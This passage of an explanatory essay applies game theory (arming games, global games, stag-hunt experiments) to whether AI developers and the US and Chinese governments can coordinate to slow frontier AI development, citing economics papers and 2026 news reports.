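*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose whether to race or pause while safety research gradually catches up with them. In the cooperative pattern, a firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety makes this pattern easier to sustain, but both firms racing forever remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Two firms could therefore have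 good reason to pace themselves but no reason to expect it of each other. Global games are meant to determine what players should expect of each other in such situations.

Other models look at doubts about rivals' capabilities rather than about the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because competitors respond by cutting back on safety. The case for making evidence public is therefore stronger for evidence about the danger than for evidence about who is ahead, though in practice a test of what a model can do may reveal both.

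In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm's doubt is about the rival itself, which might irrationally never stop.

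## Can a few determined racers start a race that nobody else wants?

A determined racer can affect a race even if it doesn't exist, because developers only have to suspect that a rival is one. Such suspicion about motives is a form of what Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, call mistrust, meaning doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how this doubt can feed on itself. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

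### The arming game

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) turned Schelling's argument into a model. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a government c and gains it m if the other doesn't build. A government that doesn't build loses d if the other does.

| | Rival doesn't arm | Rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doesn't arm** | 0 | −d |
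| **Arms** | m − c | −c |

Each government knows its own cost c but only the odds of each possible cost for its rival. The cost reflects the money spent, what else the leader would like to do with it, and how much he enjoys the prestige of new weapons. The two costs are independent, so a government can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. In a global game, by contrast, both players get estimates of the same fact.

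A government whose cost of arming is below m is a determined racer, meaning it arms regardless of what its rival does. A government with a cost between m and d has the preferences of an assurance game, and one with a cost above d never arms.

If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability r, arming is better when

c < (1 − r)m + rd

Let every cost from 0 to 10 be equally likely, with m = 1 and d = 12.

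1. One type of government in ten has a cost below 1 and arms regardless.
2. Every government therefore faces at least a 10% chance that its rival will arm. At 10%, arming is better for any cost up to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.1.
3. The chance of meeting an armed rival is now at least 21%, which raises the limit to 3.3.
4. The limit goes on rising, to 4.6, 6.1, 7.7 and 9.5. The next step gives 11.4, which is more than any government's cost, so all of them arm.

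A government with a cost of 9 has a confidence threshold of only 27%, so it would hold back if it saw a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. If two such governments knew each other's costs, mutual restraint would be risk-dominant. Because they don't, both arm and each loses 9.

Making determined racers rarer doesn't prevent the race. If m is 0.01, only one type in a thousand is a determined racer, but the chain still reaches everyone, in about 30 steps instead of 8.

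What does help is a smaller loss from being the only one without weapons. If d is 8 and m is 1 again, the limit goes from 1 to 1.7, 2.2 and 2.5, and never gets past 3.3. A third of governments arm, and both hold back 44% of the time. With d at 8 and one determined racer in a thousand, only about one government in 200 arms. (The 2004 paper assumes that d is above every possible cost. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, also cover the case where some governments would never arm.)

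### What the chain needs

The theorem in the 2004 paper depends on what it calls the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of governments with a cost of c or less. The condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c

The condition is that, for every government, the expected loss from staying unarmed if all governments with lower costs arm is at least as large as its own cost of arming. If the condition holds, everyone arms for any m above zero, however small. If it fails and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments hold back. For example, if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the expected loss F(c) × d is 1.2c when d is 12, which satisfies the condition, and 0.8c when d is 8, which doesn't.

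Determined racers can't start a general race by themselves. The chain also requires governments that are almost determined racers, then governments slightly milder than those, and so on without a gap. Suppose that 10% of governments are determined racers and the other 90% all have a cost of 5, with d at 12. A 10% risk justifies arming only for costs up to 2.1, so the 90% can hold back. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had no such chain because it included only greedy states and peaceful ones.

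It also stops if such governments exist but are scarce. Suppose the share with a cost below c is (c/10)², so that mild governments are much more common than tough ones. With m at 1 and d at 12, 1% are determined racers, and the chain ends with 1.3% of governments arming. (Everyone arming is still an equilibrium too.)

The race also depends on each government being unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew that one government's cost was 5, that government could hold back, because it would face only the 10% risk that its rival was a determined racer. The rival, knowing this, would arm only if it was a determined racer.

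### Talk that nobody enforces

Promises look useless for the reason Aumann gave about the stag hunt, because every government wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. The obvious arrangement is for each government to say truthfully whether it is tough or mild. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone still arms under that arrangement, since the toughest governments have no reason to alarm a rival by admitting that they are tough.

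A less obvious equilibrium does work. Both governments announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time. The toughest governments say "Dove" but arm anyway, the mildest say it sincerely, and only those in between say "Hawk".

- After two Doves, the mild governments hold back and the toughest arm.
- After two Hawks, neither arms, because a determined racer would have said Dove.
- After one of each, both arm.

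When d = 12 and m = 2/7, just under 3% of governments are determined racers. In the solution to the paper's equations for evenly spread costs, false doves have costs below 2, hawks have costs between 2 and 3, and true doves have costs above 3. The table shows the expected payoff of each plan to three governments.

| Government's cost | Say Hawk | Say Dove and arm | Say Dove and mean it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
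| 0.1 | −0.07 | **0.10** | −2.41 |
| 2.5 | **−2.25** | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| 9 | −8.10 | −8.80 | **−3.30** |

Saying Hawk makes the middle government's rival less likely to stay unarmed, but the government then knows exactly what the rival will do and can do the same. Being able to match the rival is most useful to a government that is neither eager to arm nor very reluctant.

With these messages, both governments hold back 50% of the time, compared with never if they can't talk. In 28% of cases, a false dove arms against a true one. Baliga and Sjöström show that whenever messages keep a race from being certain, determined racers will sometimes arm against an unarmed rival.

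They also prove that the chance of a race goes to nearly zero as determined racers become rarer. In this example it falls slowly.

| Determined racers | All who say Dove and arm | Chance that both hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | no such equilibrium | 0% |
| 2.9% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.18% | 8% | 81% |
| 0.0014% | 0.8% | 98% |

So "rare enough" can mean one in 70,000. The other percentages are worse because governments that are close to being determined racers also lie. The messages also work only if both sides expect them to, because if one government ignores what its rival says, the rival has no reason to listen either.

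Baliga and Sjöström give historical illustrations of the three roles. Churchill was sincere, as a Dove would be, when he proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" in 1913, and the Germans responded as Hawks. In 1935 Hitler signed a treaty limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, but he had no intention of honoring it. Their third case, Ronald Reagan, fits less well, because he called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it, whereas in the model one Hawk and one Dove end in a race.

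Talk helps less when two sides are unsure about the situation they share than when they are unsure about each other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study two states that don't know whether the gain from attacking a cooperative rival is large enough to make their game a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a private signal, and neither cooperates, however favourable its signal. Letting one state send the other a message from a finite list doesn't change this, and messages from both sides also fail under some conditions. AI developers have both kinds of doubt, so even after a convincing statement of good motives, they might still race because their estimates of the danger differ.

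### When more dangerous weapons make peace harder

In the arming game, a government caught unarmed suffers a fixed loss. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, ask how that loss changes as weapons become more destructive. In their model, two groups decide in every period whether to attack each other, and the first attack starts a war. In the assurance game's notation, R is the value of lasting peace, T is the payoff from a surprise attack, P is the payoff if both attack at once, and S is the victim's payoff in a surprise attack.

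If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as R is at least T. The victim's payoff doesn't matter, because nobody expects to be a victim. If each has a slightly different private estimate of the value of peace, it lasts only if

R − T > P − S

This is the condition for risk dominance, as in other global games. When the errors are tiny, surprise attacks almost never happen, but whether there is peace still depends on the fear of them.

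More destructive weapons lower T, which is the usual argument for deterrence. But they can also lower S much more than P, which increases the reward for striking before the other side does. In the following invented example, peace is worth 10.

| Weapons | T | P | S | Peace possible if both know its value | Peace possible with private doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 8 | 5 | 4 | yes | yes |
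| Stronger | 7 | 4 | −1 | yes | no |
| Devastating | −20 | −21 | −22 | yes | yes |

With the stronger weapons, a surprise attack gains less, but being the victim of one is so much worse that both groups attack. With devastating weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first, and attacking is never worthwhile. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent open war between the superpowers during the Cold War, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

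Two other results reverse under strategic risk. Unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one has little to gain from striking first, although the weaker one must still be able to inflict losses on an attacker. A promise that peacekeepers will arrive late can also help. If both sides know the value of peace, the promise only makes war less frightening to the attacker, but under strategic risk it also limits what a victim stands to lose.

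The same thing can happen in the AI race without an attack. A new capability might make advanced AI more dangerous for everybody and make defeat worse. In the simple payoff model, raising q from 15% to 20% and lowering L from −1 to −5 reduces the payoff of racing alone from −0.50 to −1.00. A developer that was sure of its rival's restraint would therefore have less reason to cheat. But the confidence in a rival's restraint that a developer needs in order to hold back rises from 63% to 71%, so a developer that wasn't sure would be less likely to hold back.

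### Who is supposed to be the determined racer?

In American debate, the determined racer is usually China. When Amodei extended his call for a slower pace to authoritarian governments, a reporter for the news site TheWrap asked whether China would voluntarily slow its progress and gave a personal opinion: "Fat chance." The Chinese developer DeepSeek had not replied to a request for comment. The columnist in The New Indian Express thought Amodei made a similar assumption in his essay, because he asked for export controls to hold back a rival that would not stop.

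An observer in Beijing could find plenty of evidence that the determined racer is American. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China led, according to The New Indian Express. Meta is a candidate among companies, since Mark Zuckerberg talks every quarter about reaching superintelligence.

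Most of these remarks are about how bad it would be to lose, which is d in the arming game. A government can fear losing and still prefer that both sides stop. Trump's dismissal of the danger is better evidence of a determined racer, because someone who expects no disaster gives up little by racing. But this is still weak evidence, since politicians also speak to voters and to the other side's negotiators.

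Fear of defeat can be enough, however, to make everyone race. Suppose that two developers have the payoffs of the simple model (W = 1, D = −9), and that each regards every value between 0 and 50% as equally likely for its rival's estimate of q, whatever its own estimate. Developers with estimates below 10% are determined racers, so one in five developers is a determined racer. If the payoff from defeat (L) is −1, the estimate below which a developer races rises only from 10% to 13%, and about a quarter of developers race. If L is −9, that limit rises from 10% to 20%, then to 32.5%, and then past 50%, so all of them race, although the share of determined racers is the same. If both governments believe that nothing else would matter after a defeat, the second case applies to them.

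Outsiders can encourage such beliefs. Thucydides describes how, before the Peloponnesian War, diplomats from Corcyra persuaded Athens to intervene on their side by arguing that a frightened Sparta was going to fight anyway. Corinth's diplomats meanwhile told Sparta not to wait for Athens to grow stronger. Baliga and Sjöström retell the story in their 2011 paper, which argues that cheap talk by a third party can make such conflicts more likely. A contractor or political faction that gained from an AI race could encourage the same fears by describing the rival as unstoppable.

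Racing doesn't correct a mistaken belief of this kind. In the arming game with m at 1 and d at 12, 81% of pairs contain no determined racer, yet both governments arm in every pair. A government that put the chance of a determined rival at 10% should still put it at 10% after seeing its rival arm, because a frightened rival would have armed too. But each government may take its rival's arming as proof that it was right to arm.

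## Is restraint harder with more developers and governments?

So far we have assumed that each developer or government has a single rival. The AI race has several developers in each of several countries, and each must take all the others into account when deciding whether to hold back. Whether this makes restraint harder depends on how many of them need to hold back and whether they decide separately.

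### One racer is enough

Suppose that five developers have the payoffs of the simple model (W = 1, L = −1, D = −9), all put q at 15%, and benefit from restraint only if all five restrain. The confidence threshold is still 63%, but each developer must now be 63% sure that all four rivals will hold back. If the rivals decide independently and the developer trusts them equally, it must be about 89% sure of each, because 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.63. A developer that was 80% sure of each rival would be only 41% sure that all four would restrain.

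The table shows how sure a developer must be of each rival, for thresholds that came up earlier in the simple model.

| Threshold for the whole group | 1 rival | 2 rivals | 4 rivals | 9 rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 26% | 51% | 71% | 86% |
| 63% | 63% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 84% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

But a developer loses less by holding back when several rivals race, because joining them would give it a smaller chance of winning. This barely changes the result, because when a developer trusts its rivals this much, if restraint fails, most likely only one of them has raced. Even counting the smaller loss, the developer has to be 89% sure that each rival will hold back.

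### When restraint by most developers is enough

Restraint can be worthwhile even if some rivals race, for example when those rivals are too far behind to win. Suppose again that there are five developers, but each does better to hold back if enough of the other four do.

| Rivals who must restrain | Confidence needed in each (threshold 63%) | Confidence needed in each (threshold 84%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
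| All four | 89% | 96% |
| Any three | 69% | 81% |
| Any two | 46% | 62% |
| Any one | 22% | 37% |

If restraint is worthwhile for a developer when two of its four rivals also hold back, the developer needs less confidence in each rival than it would with only one rival. Restraint may therefore be easier for five developers than for two.

The same comparison applies when developers have small private doubts. In a global game, a developer whose estimate of q is exactly at the switching point thinks its estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five. It therefore sees a one in five chance that all four rivals have higher estimates and will restrain. If all must restrain, and the loss from holding back is the same however many rivals race, the developers race at any q below 36%, compared with 18% for two developers. If restraint by any three of the four rivals is enough, the threshold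 is 22%, and if any two are enough, it is 16%.

These calculations treat the developers as interchangeable, which they aren't. If two of the five are far ahead, each may need to be confident only that the other will show restraint.

They also assume that a developer still prefers to restrain when more rivals hold back than necessary, which may be false. If restraint by four of five developers is enough to prevent a disaster, each would like to be the one that races while the others hold back. Restraint is then a developer's best choice only if exactly three of its four rivals restrain. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to restrain, the chance of exactly three is at most about 42%, so a developer that had to be 63% sure of it would race however likely it thought its rivals were to restrain. An agreement among four specific developers could still be stable, but the five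 would first have to settle which of them gets to race.

### Rivals who move together

The assumption that rivals decide independently is a strong one, because the leading developers see the same incidents, hire from the same pool of people and, within one country, obey the same laws. If all four rivals always made the same choice, they would be like a single rival, and 63% confidence would be enough again. If there were instead a 50% chance that a shared event led all four to the same choice, and they otherwise decided independently, a developer would have to be 82% sure that each would show restraint.

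Restraint isn't always easier when rivals move together. If a developer needs at least two of its four rivals to hold back for its own restraint to be worthwhile, it must be 46% confident in each rival when they decide separately and 63% confident when they all move together. Separate decisions spread the risk, which helps only if restraint can still be worthwhile when some rivals race.

### Early models of many teams

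*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between many teams. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

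Suppose, for example, that losing is as bad as a disaster, and that the largest possible difference in capability gives as much advantage as abandoning safety altogether. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each cuts its safety to its chance of winning, which is 50% with two teams and 20% with five. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If they know everyone's capability, the teams that are behind abandon safety, and the leader's safety level equals its lead as a share of the largest possible lead. That share averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

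Players in this model cannot choose to stop. Roussel and colleagues replaced its sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and allowed a catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race. According to them, those changes produce the Trust world (the assurance game) and the Subversion world, neither of which appears in the earlier model. But they cut the number of players to two, arguing that very few states have the necessary computing power and talent, so their preprint doesn't cover how a mutual pause would fare among many players.

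*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) kept the many teams but dropped the assumption that they reason well. In its computer model, 100 developers copy whatever strategy has been doing better and occasionally switch at random. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Two boundaries matter when the finish line is close.

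- If p is above 1 − 1/s, everyone would do better if everyone were safe.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe strategies also spread through the population.

Between the two boundaries, unsafe development takes over even though all the developers would be better off developing safely. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this dilemma zone covers risks from 33% to 78%.

Those figures are for races between two developers. In larger races the zone grows, and there is no longer a region where safety spreads by itself, because a bigger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Extending the calculation to races of five puts the upper boundary at about 94%.

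Later papers from the same group changed the incentives and the connections between developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021) found that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down but can also suppress useful innovation, whereas rewarding safe ones can avoid that problem. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022) models a race in which a few developers have far more connections and influence than the rest. This makes the conflict between private and common interest much weaker, and influencing a minority can move the whole population towards safety. The model somewhat resembles AI, where a few companies set the pace, but its developers copy successful neighbours, which is quite different from a company deciding whether to stop for a year.

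### Companies inside countries

AI companies compete within each country, and the countries compete with one another. For the first race, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. For the second, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, but says that checking compliance would be a serious challenge.

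When governments can bind their own companies, there are fewer separate actors whose restraint is in doubt. Suppose five American and three Chinese developers are in the race, restraint succeeds only if all eight hold back, and the threshold is 63%.

| Who can bind its own companies | Separate doubts facing the American side | Confidence needed in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither government | 7 | 94% |
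| The American government | 3 | 86% |
| Both governments | 1 | 63% |

An American law alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place. If an American company is 90% sure that each of its four American rivals will hold back, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the Chinese side will, it sees a 33% chance that everyone will. A perfectly enforced American law would raise that to 50%, still below 63%.

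But a slowdown of a few weeks may not need the Chinese developers, since it mostly requires confidence in other American companies. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay uses up roughly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese ones.

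Anthropic's approach fits this pattern. Acting alone, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models. Amodei wants Congress to make all American developers, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he described in November, so American companies could not slow down for that long without losing the lead or slowing China down too. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Export controls don't require confidence in Chinese restraint, though a Chinese official could easily take them as evidence that the Americans are racing.

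### What the leader and the follower stand to lose

In the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, racing against a pausing rival helps a laggard more than a frontrunner. Pausing while the rival races also harms the two to different degrees, as their chances of winning in the winner-takes-all example show.

| | Both make the same choice | It pauses, the rival races | It races, the rival pauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
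| Frontrunner | 88% | 62% | 97% |
| Laggard | 12% | 3% | 38% |

A frontrunner that holds back alone loses 26 percentage points, while a laggard loses 9. The frontrunner therefore risks more if the other side breaks an agreement, and the laggard has more to gain by breaking one. If the United States is ahead, it has good reason to insist on checking what China does, even if Chinese leaders sincerely worry about AI.

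Many American officials and commentators think Chinese restraint is very unlikely. After the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. It cited a plan for superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first.

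Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as part of an American narrative that a race is already under way. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so. If they are right, American estimates of China's willingness to hold back are too low. But a country can race without aiming for superintelligence, because commercial competition would also push its companies to build better models.

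Statements from China partly support both sides. At a Hong Kong forum held after Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published their November essays, Chinese academics and advisers rejected calls for a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered most and that any restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Experts at the forum also favoured working with the United States on safety. None of them speaks for a Chinese developer, but their remarks would give an American company little reason to expect a Chinese pause.

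### The US–China dialogue

The two governments do have a way to discuss this. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

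Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could bring their estimates of the danger closer together, and an incident channel could give both the same evidence. But neither measure would show one government whether the other was prepared to slow down.

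Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, that Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of the technology, and that the details of the incident channel were still undecided. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

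The two sides then set the next round for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. There seems to be no public account of what that round produced. The two sides prepared the dialogue within their trade negotiations, so it may also depend on how those go. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

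## What do people do when they play these games in the laboratory?

Economists have tested these theories since the late 1980s by paying people, usually students, to play assurance games. In most of the experiments the players know the payoffs exactly and can't talk to one another, so they are unsure only of what the others will do. The results partly support risk dominance and give less support to payoff dominance. They also show that a group's early history matters a great deal.

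### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort.

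| Own effort | Lowest effort among the others is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

This is a stag hunt with seven equilibria, one for each effort level that everyone might choose, and every student earns the most when everyone chooses 7. A student choosing between 7 and 1 gains 60 cents from choosing 7 if everyone else does too, and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. The threshold for choosing 7 is therefore a 50% chance that everyone else does. A student in a pair needs to be 50% sure of one partner, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be 95% sure of each of the others, if they choose independently.

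The large groups did badly. Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the students' first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% chose the lowest effort. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% chose the highest effort in the first round and 96% did by the fifth, so the students evidently understood the game. When the cost of effort came back, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

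Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Among those who got a new partner every round, effort showed no clear trend. So a small group wasn't enough by itself to produce high effort. A student with a permanent partner could choose a high effort now in the hope that the partner would follow, which makes little sense when the partner changes every round. Like the permanent pairs, AI developers face the same rivals for years, but there are more than two of them.

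In the minimum-effort game, one person can ruin the result for everybody. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also had groups of nine students play a version in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so a single low choice did little harm. Nearly every group settled within five or ten rounds on the median effort it started with, even though a higher one would have paid everyone more. For AI, the closest parallel is a race in which restraint by most developers is enough. These results suggest that one racer would not end restraint in such a group, but also that a group that started badly would not recover by itself.

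### How cooperation varies with the threshold

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and colleagues (1990) tested payoff dominance in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*. They gave players a third option that a rational player would never choose, because another option paid more whatever the opponent did. The players often failed to reach the equilibrium that was better for both. Changing the third option's payoffs also affected which equilibrium they reached, although neither equilibrium involved that option.

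In 1992 the same team had 30 people play a plain stag hunt with a threshold of 80%, and an overwhelming majority of choices were hare. Other experimenters found the opposite in similar games. To find out why, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight experiments with 970 subjects. They describe each game by the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still a best choice. This is 100% minus the confidence threshold, so their results also show how behaviour changes with the threshold.

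In the two pooled games with a threshold of 33%, nearly everyone chose stag by the eighth round. At thresholds between 50% and 90%, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90%. Everyone in some groups chose stag even though mutual hare was risk-dominant. Part of the variation arose because people chose stag more when the same pairs met more often.

Since most of the earlier games had similar thresholds, Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own experiment at Brown University. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each, and two hare hunters got 60 each. Only the payoffs for mismatched choices varied between games. The table shows nine of the 16 games.

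| Hare alone | Stag alone | Threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 20 | 38% | 73% | 91% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

In the first round, four students in ten chose stag even when they needed to be 91% sure that their partner would choose it too. With experience, students moved towards stag when this threshold was low and towards hare when it was high. Risk dominance predicts stag below a threshold of 50% and hare above it, but in the last round only 40% of the students chose stag at a threshold of 47%, and half chose it at 80%.

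The size of the loss from being the only one to hunt stag may explain some of the exceptions. A lone stag hunter earns 50 points less than they would by hunting hare in the game with a threshold of 43%, and 20 points less in the game with a threshold of 44%. By the last round, 57% chose stag in the first game and 84% in the second. The loss is also only 20 points in the game with a threshold of 80%. If this is right, reducing the loss from being the only developer to show restraint may help more than its effect on the threshold suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because results varied widely between sessions with identical payoffs. In the game with a threshold of 43%, stag hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

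Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain these results. Another 70 students played for points that set their chance of winning $35, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. Their choices were almost the same.

The payoffs of a game don't fully determine how people play it, because the other games on the screen did matter. Dal Bó and colleagues had 134 more students each play just one of the games, with a threshold of either 40% or 62%. In both games, a larger share chose stag than when the same game was one of 16. At 62%, that share grew with experience, although mutual hare was risk-dominant. In the 16-game version, students were more likely to choose stag in the first round if the neighbouring games on the screen favoured it.

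Dal Bó and colleagues find the same pattern in a survey of 15 papers on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which become assurance games when the future matters enough. Few people cooperate when cooperation isn't risk-dominant. When it is, cooperation rises as the threshold falls.

### Stronger incentives and changing games

Two games can have the same threshold but different stakes. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) tested the effect of stakes in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. They used three stag hunts, each with a threshold of 80%, and 64 subjects played each one for 75 rounds. In the game with the strongest incentives, a player lost 10 by choosing hare when the partner chose stag, and 40 by choosing stag when the partner chose hare. These losses were 5 and 20 in the middle game, and 3 and 12 in the weakest.

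In the data collected by Dal Bó and colleagues, 53% of subjects chose stag in the first round of the game with the strongest incentives, and 31% chose it in the eighth. In the game with intermediate incentives, the share fell from 70% to 55%. In the game with the weakest incentives, pooled with a later experiment that used equivalent payoffs, it fell only from 75% to 71%. Stronger incentives made people abandon stag faster. When mutual racing is risk-dominant, larger penalties for mistakes can speed up the move to racing.

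Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) found the opposite tendency in *Strategic Similarity and Emergent Conventions*. Their subjects also played a long series of stag hunts, but the payoffs changed slightly every round and the experimenters shuffled the labels of the options, so nobody could simply repeat the option that had worked last time. With experience, most groups adopted the rule of choosing the option that was best for both players, even when the other option was risk-dominant.

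One explanation is that people who can't rely on habit look for a principle, and "pick the best outcome for both of us" is easy to find. AI developers also face a game that changes from year to year, so this result is more encouraging for them than the other results. But the subjects developed their convention over many rounds in which a mistake cost a few cents.

### Private signals in the laboratory

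In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had groups of fifteen people choose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of them chose it. The game represents speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. The payment for the risky option varied. In some sessions it was common knowledge, while in others each person saw only a slightly inaccurate private signal of it.

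In theory, private signals lead to a single switching point, while common knowledge allows several equilibria. In the experiment, behavior differed little between the two. In both, people chose the safe payment when the value of the risky option was low and the risky option when it was high. With common knowledge, they switched to the risky option at lower values than the global-game solution predicts, closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. With private signals, they switched closer to the predicted point. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the switching points moved in the direction the theory predicts. Outcomes were also as predictable with common knowledge as with private signals, although the theory might suggest they would be less predictable.

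Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, had a switching point of 21.6%. If they behaved like these subjects, making the evidence public would only slightly lower the estimate of danger at which they hold back. The theory also implies that precise public evidence makes the result unpredictable, but this problem looks less serious in practice.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), measures how confident people are in one another. A person makes a series of choices between a sure amount of money and a risky option, which is either a lottery with known odds or an option that pays if enough people in the group choose it. If someone gives up the group option for the same sure amount as a lottery with a 40% chance of winning, she is acting as if she thought the group had a 40% chance of success.

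Measured this way, most people were too pessimistic when success required only a few participants and too optimistic when it required many. Developers with the same bias would be too confident in a pause that needs everyone to take part, and not confident enough in one that only a few of them could make worthwhile. A risk-neutral player's best response to what people actually did was close to the global-game solution, so the theory may be a good guide to how to play even where it describes people's behaviour imperfectly.

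### Getting out of the bad equilibrium

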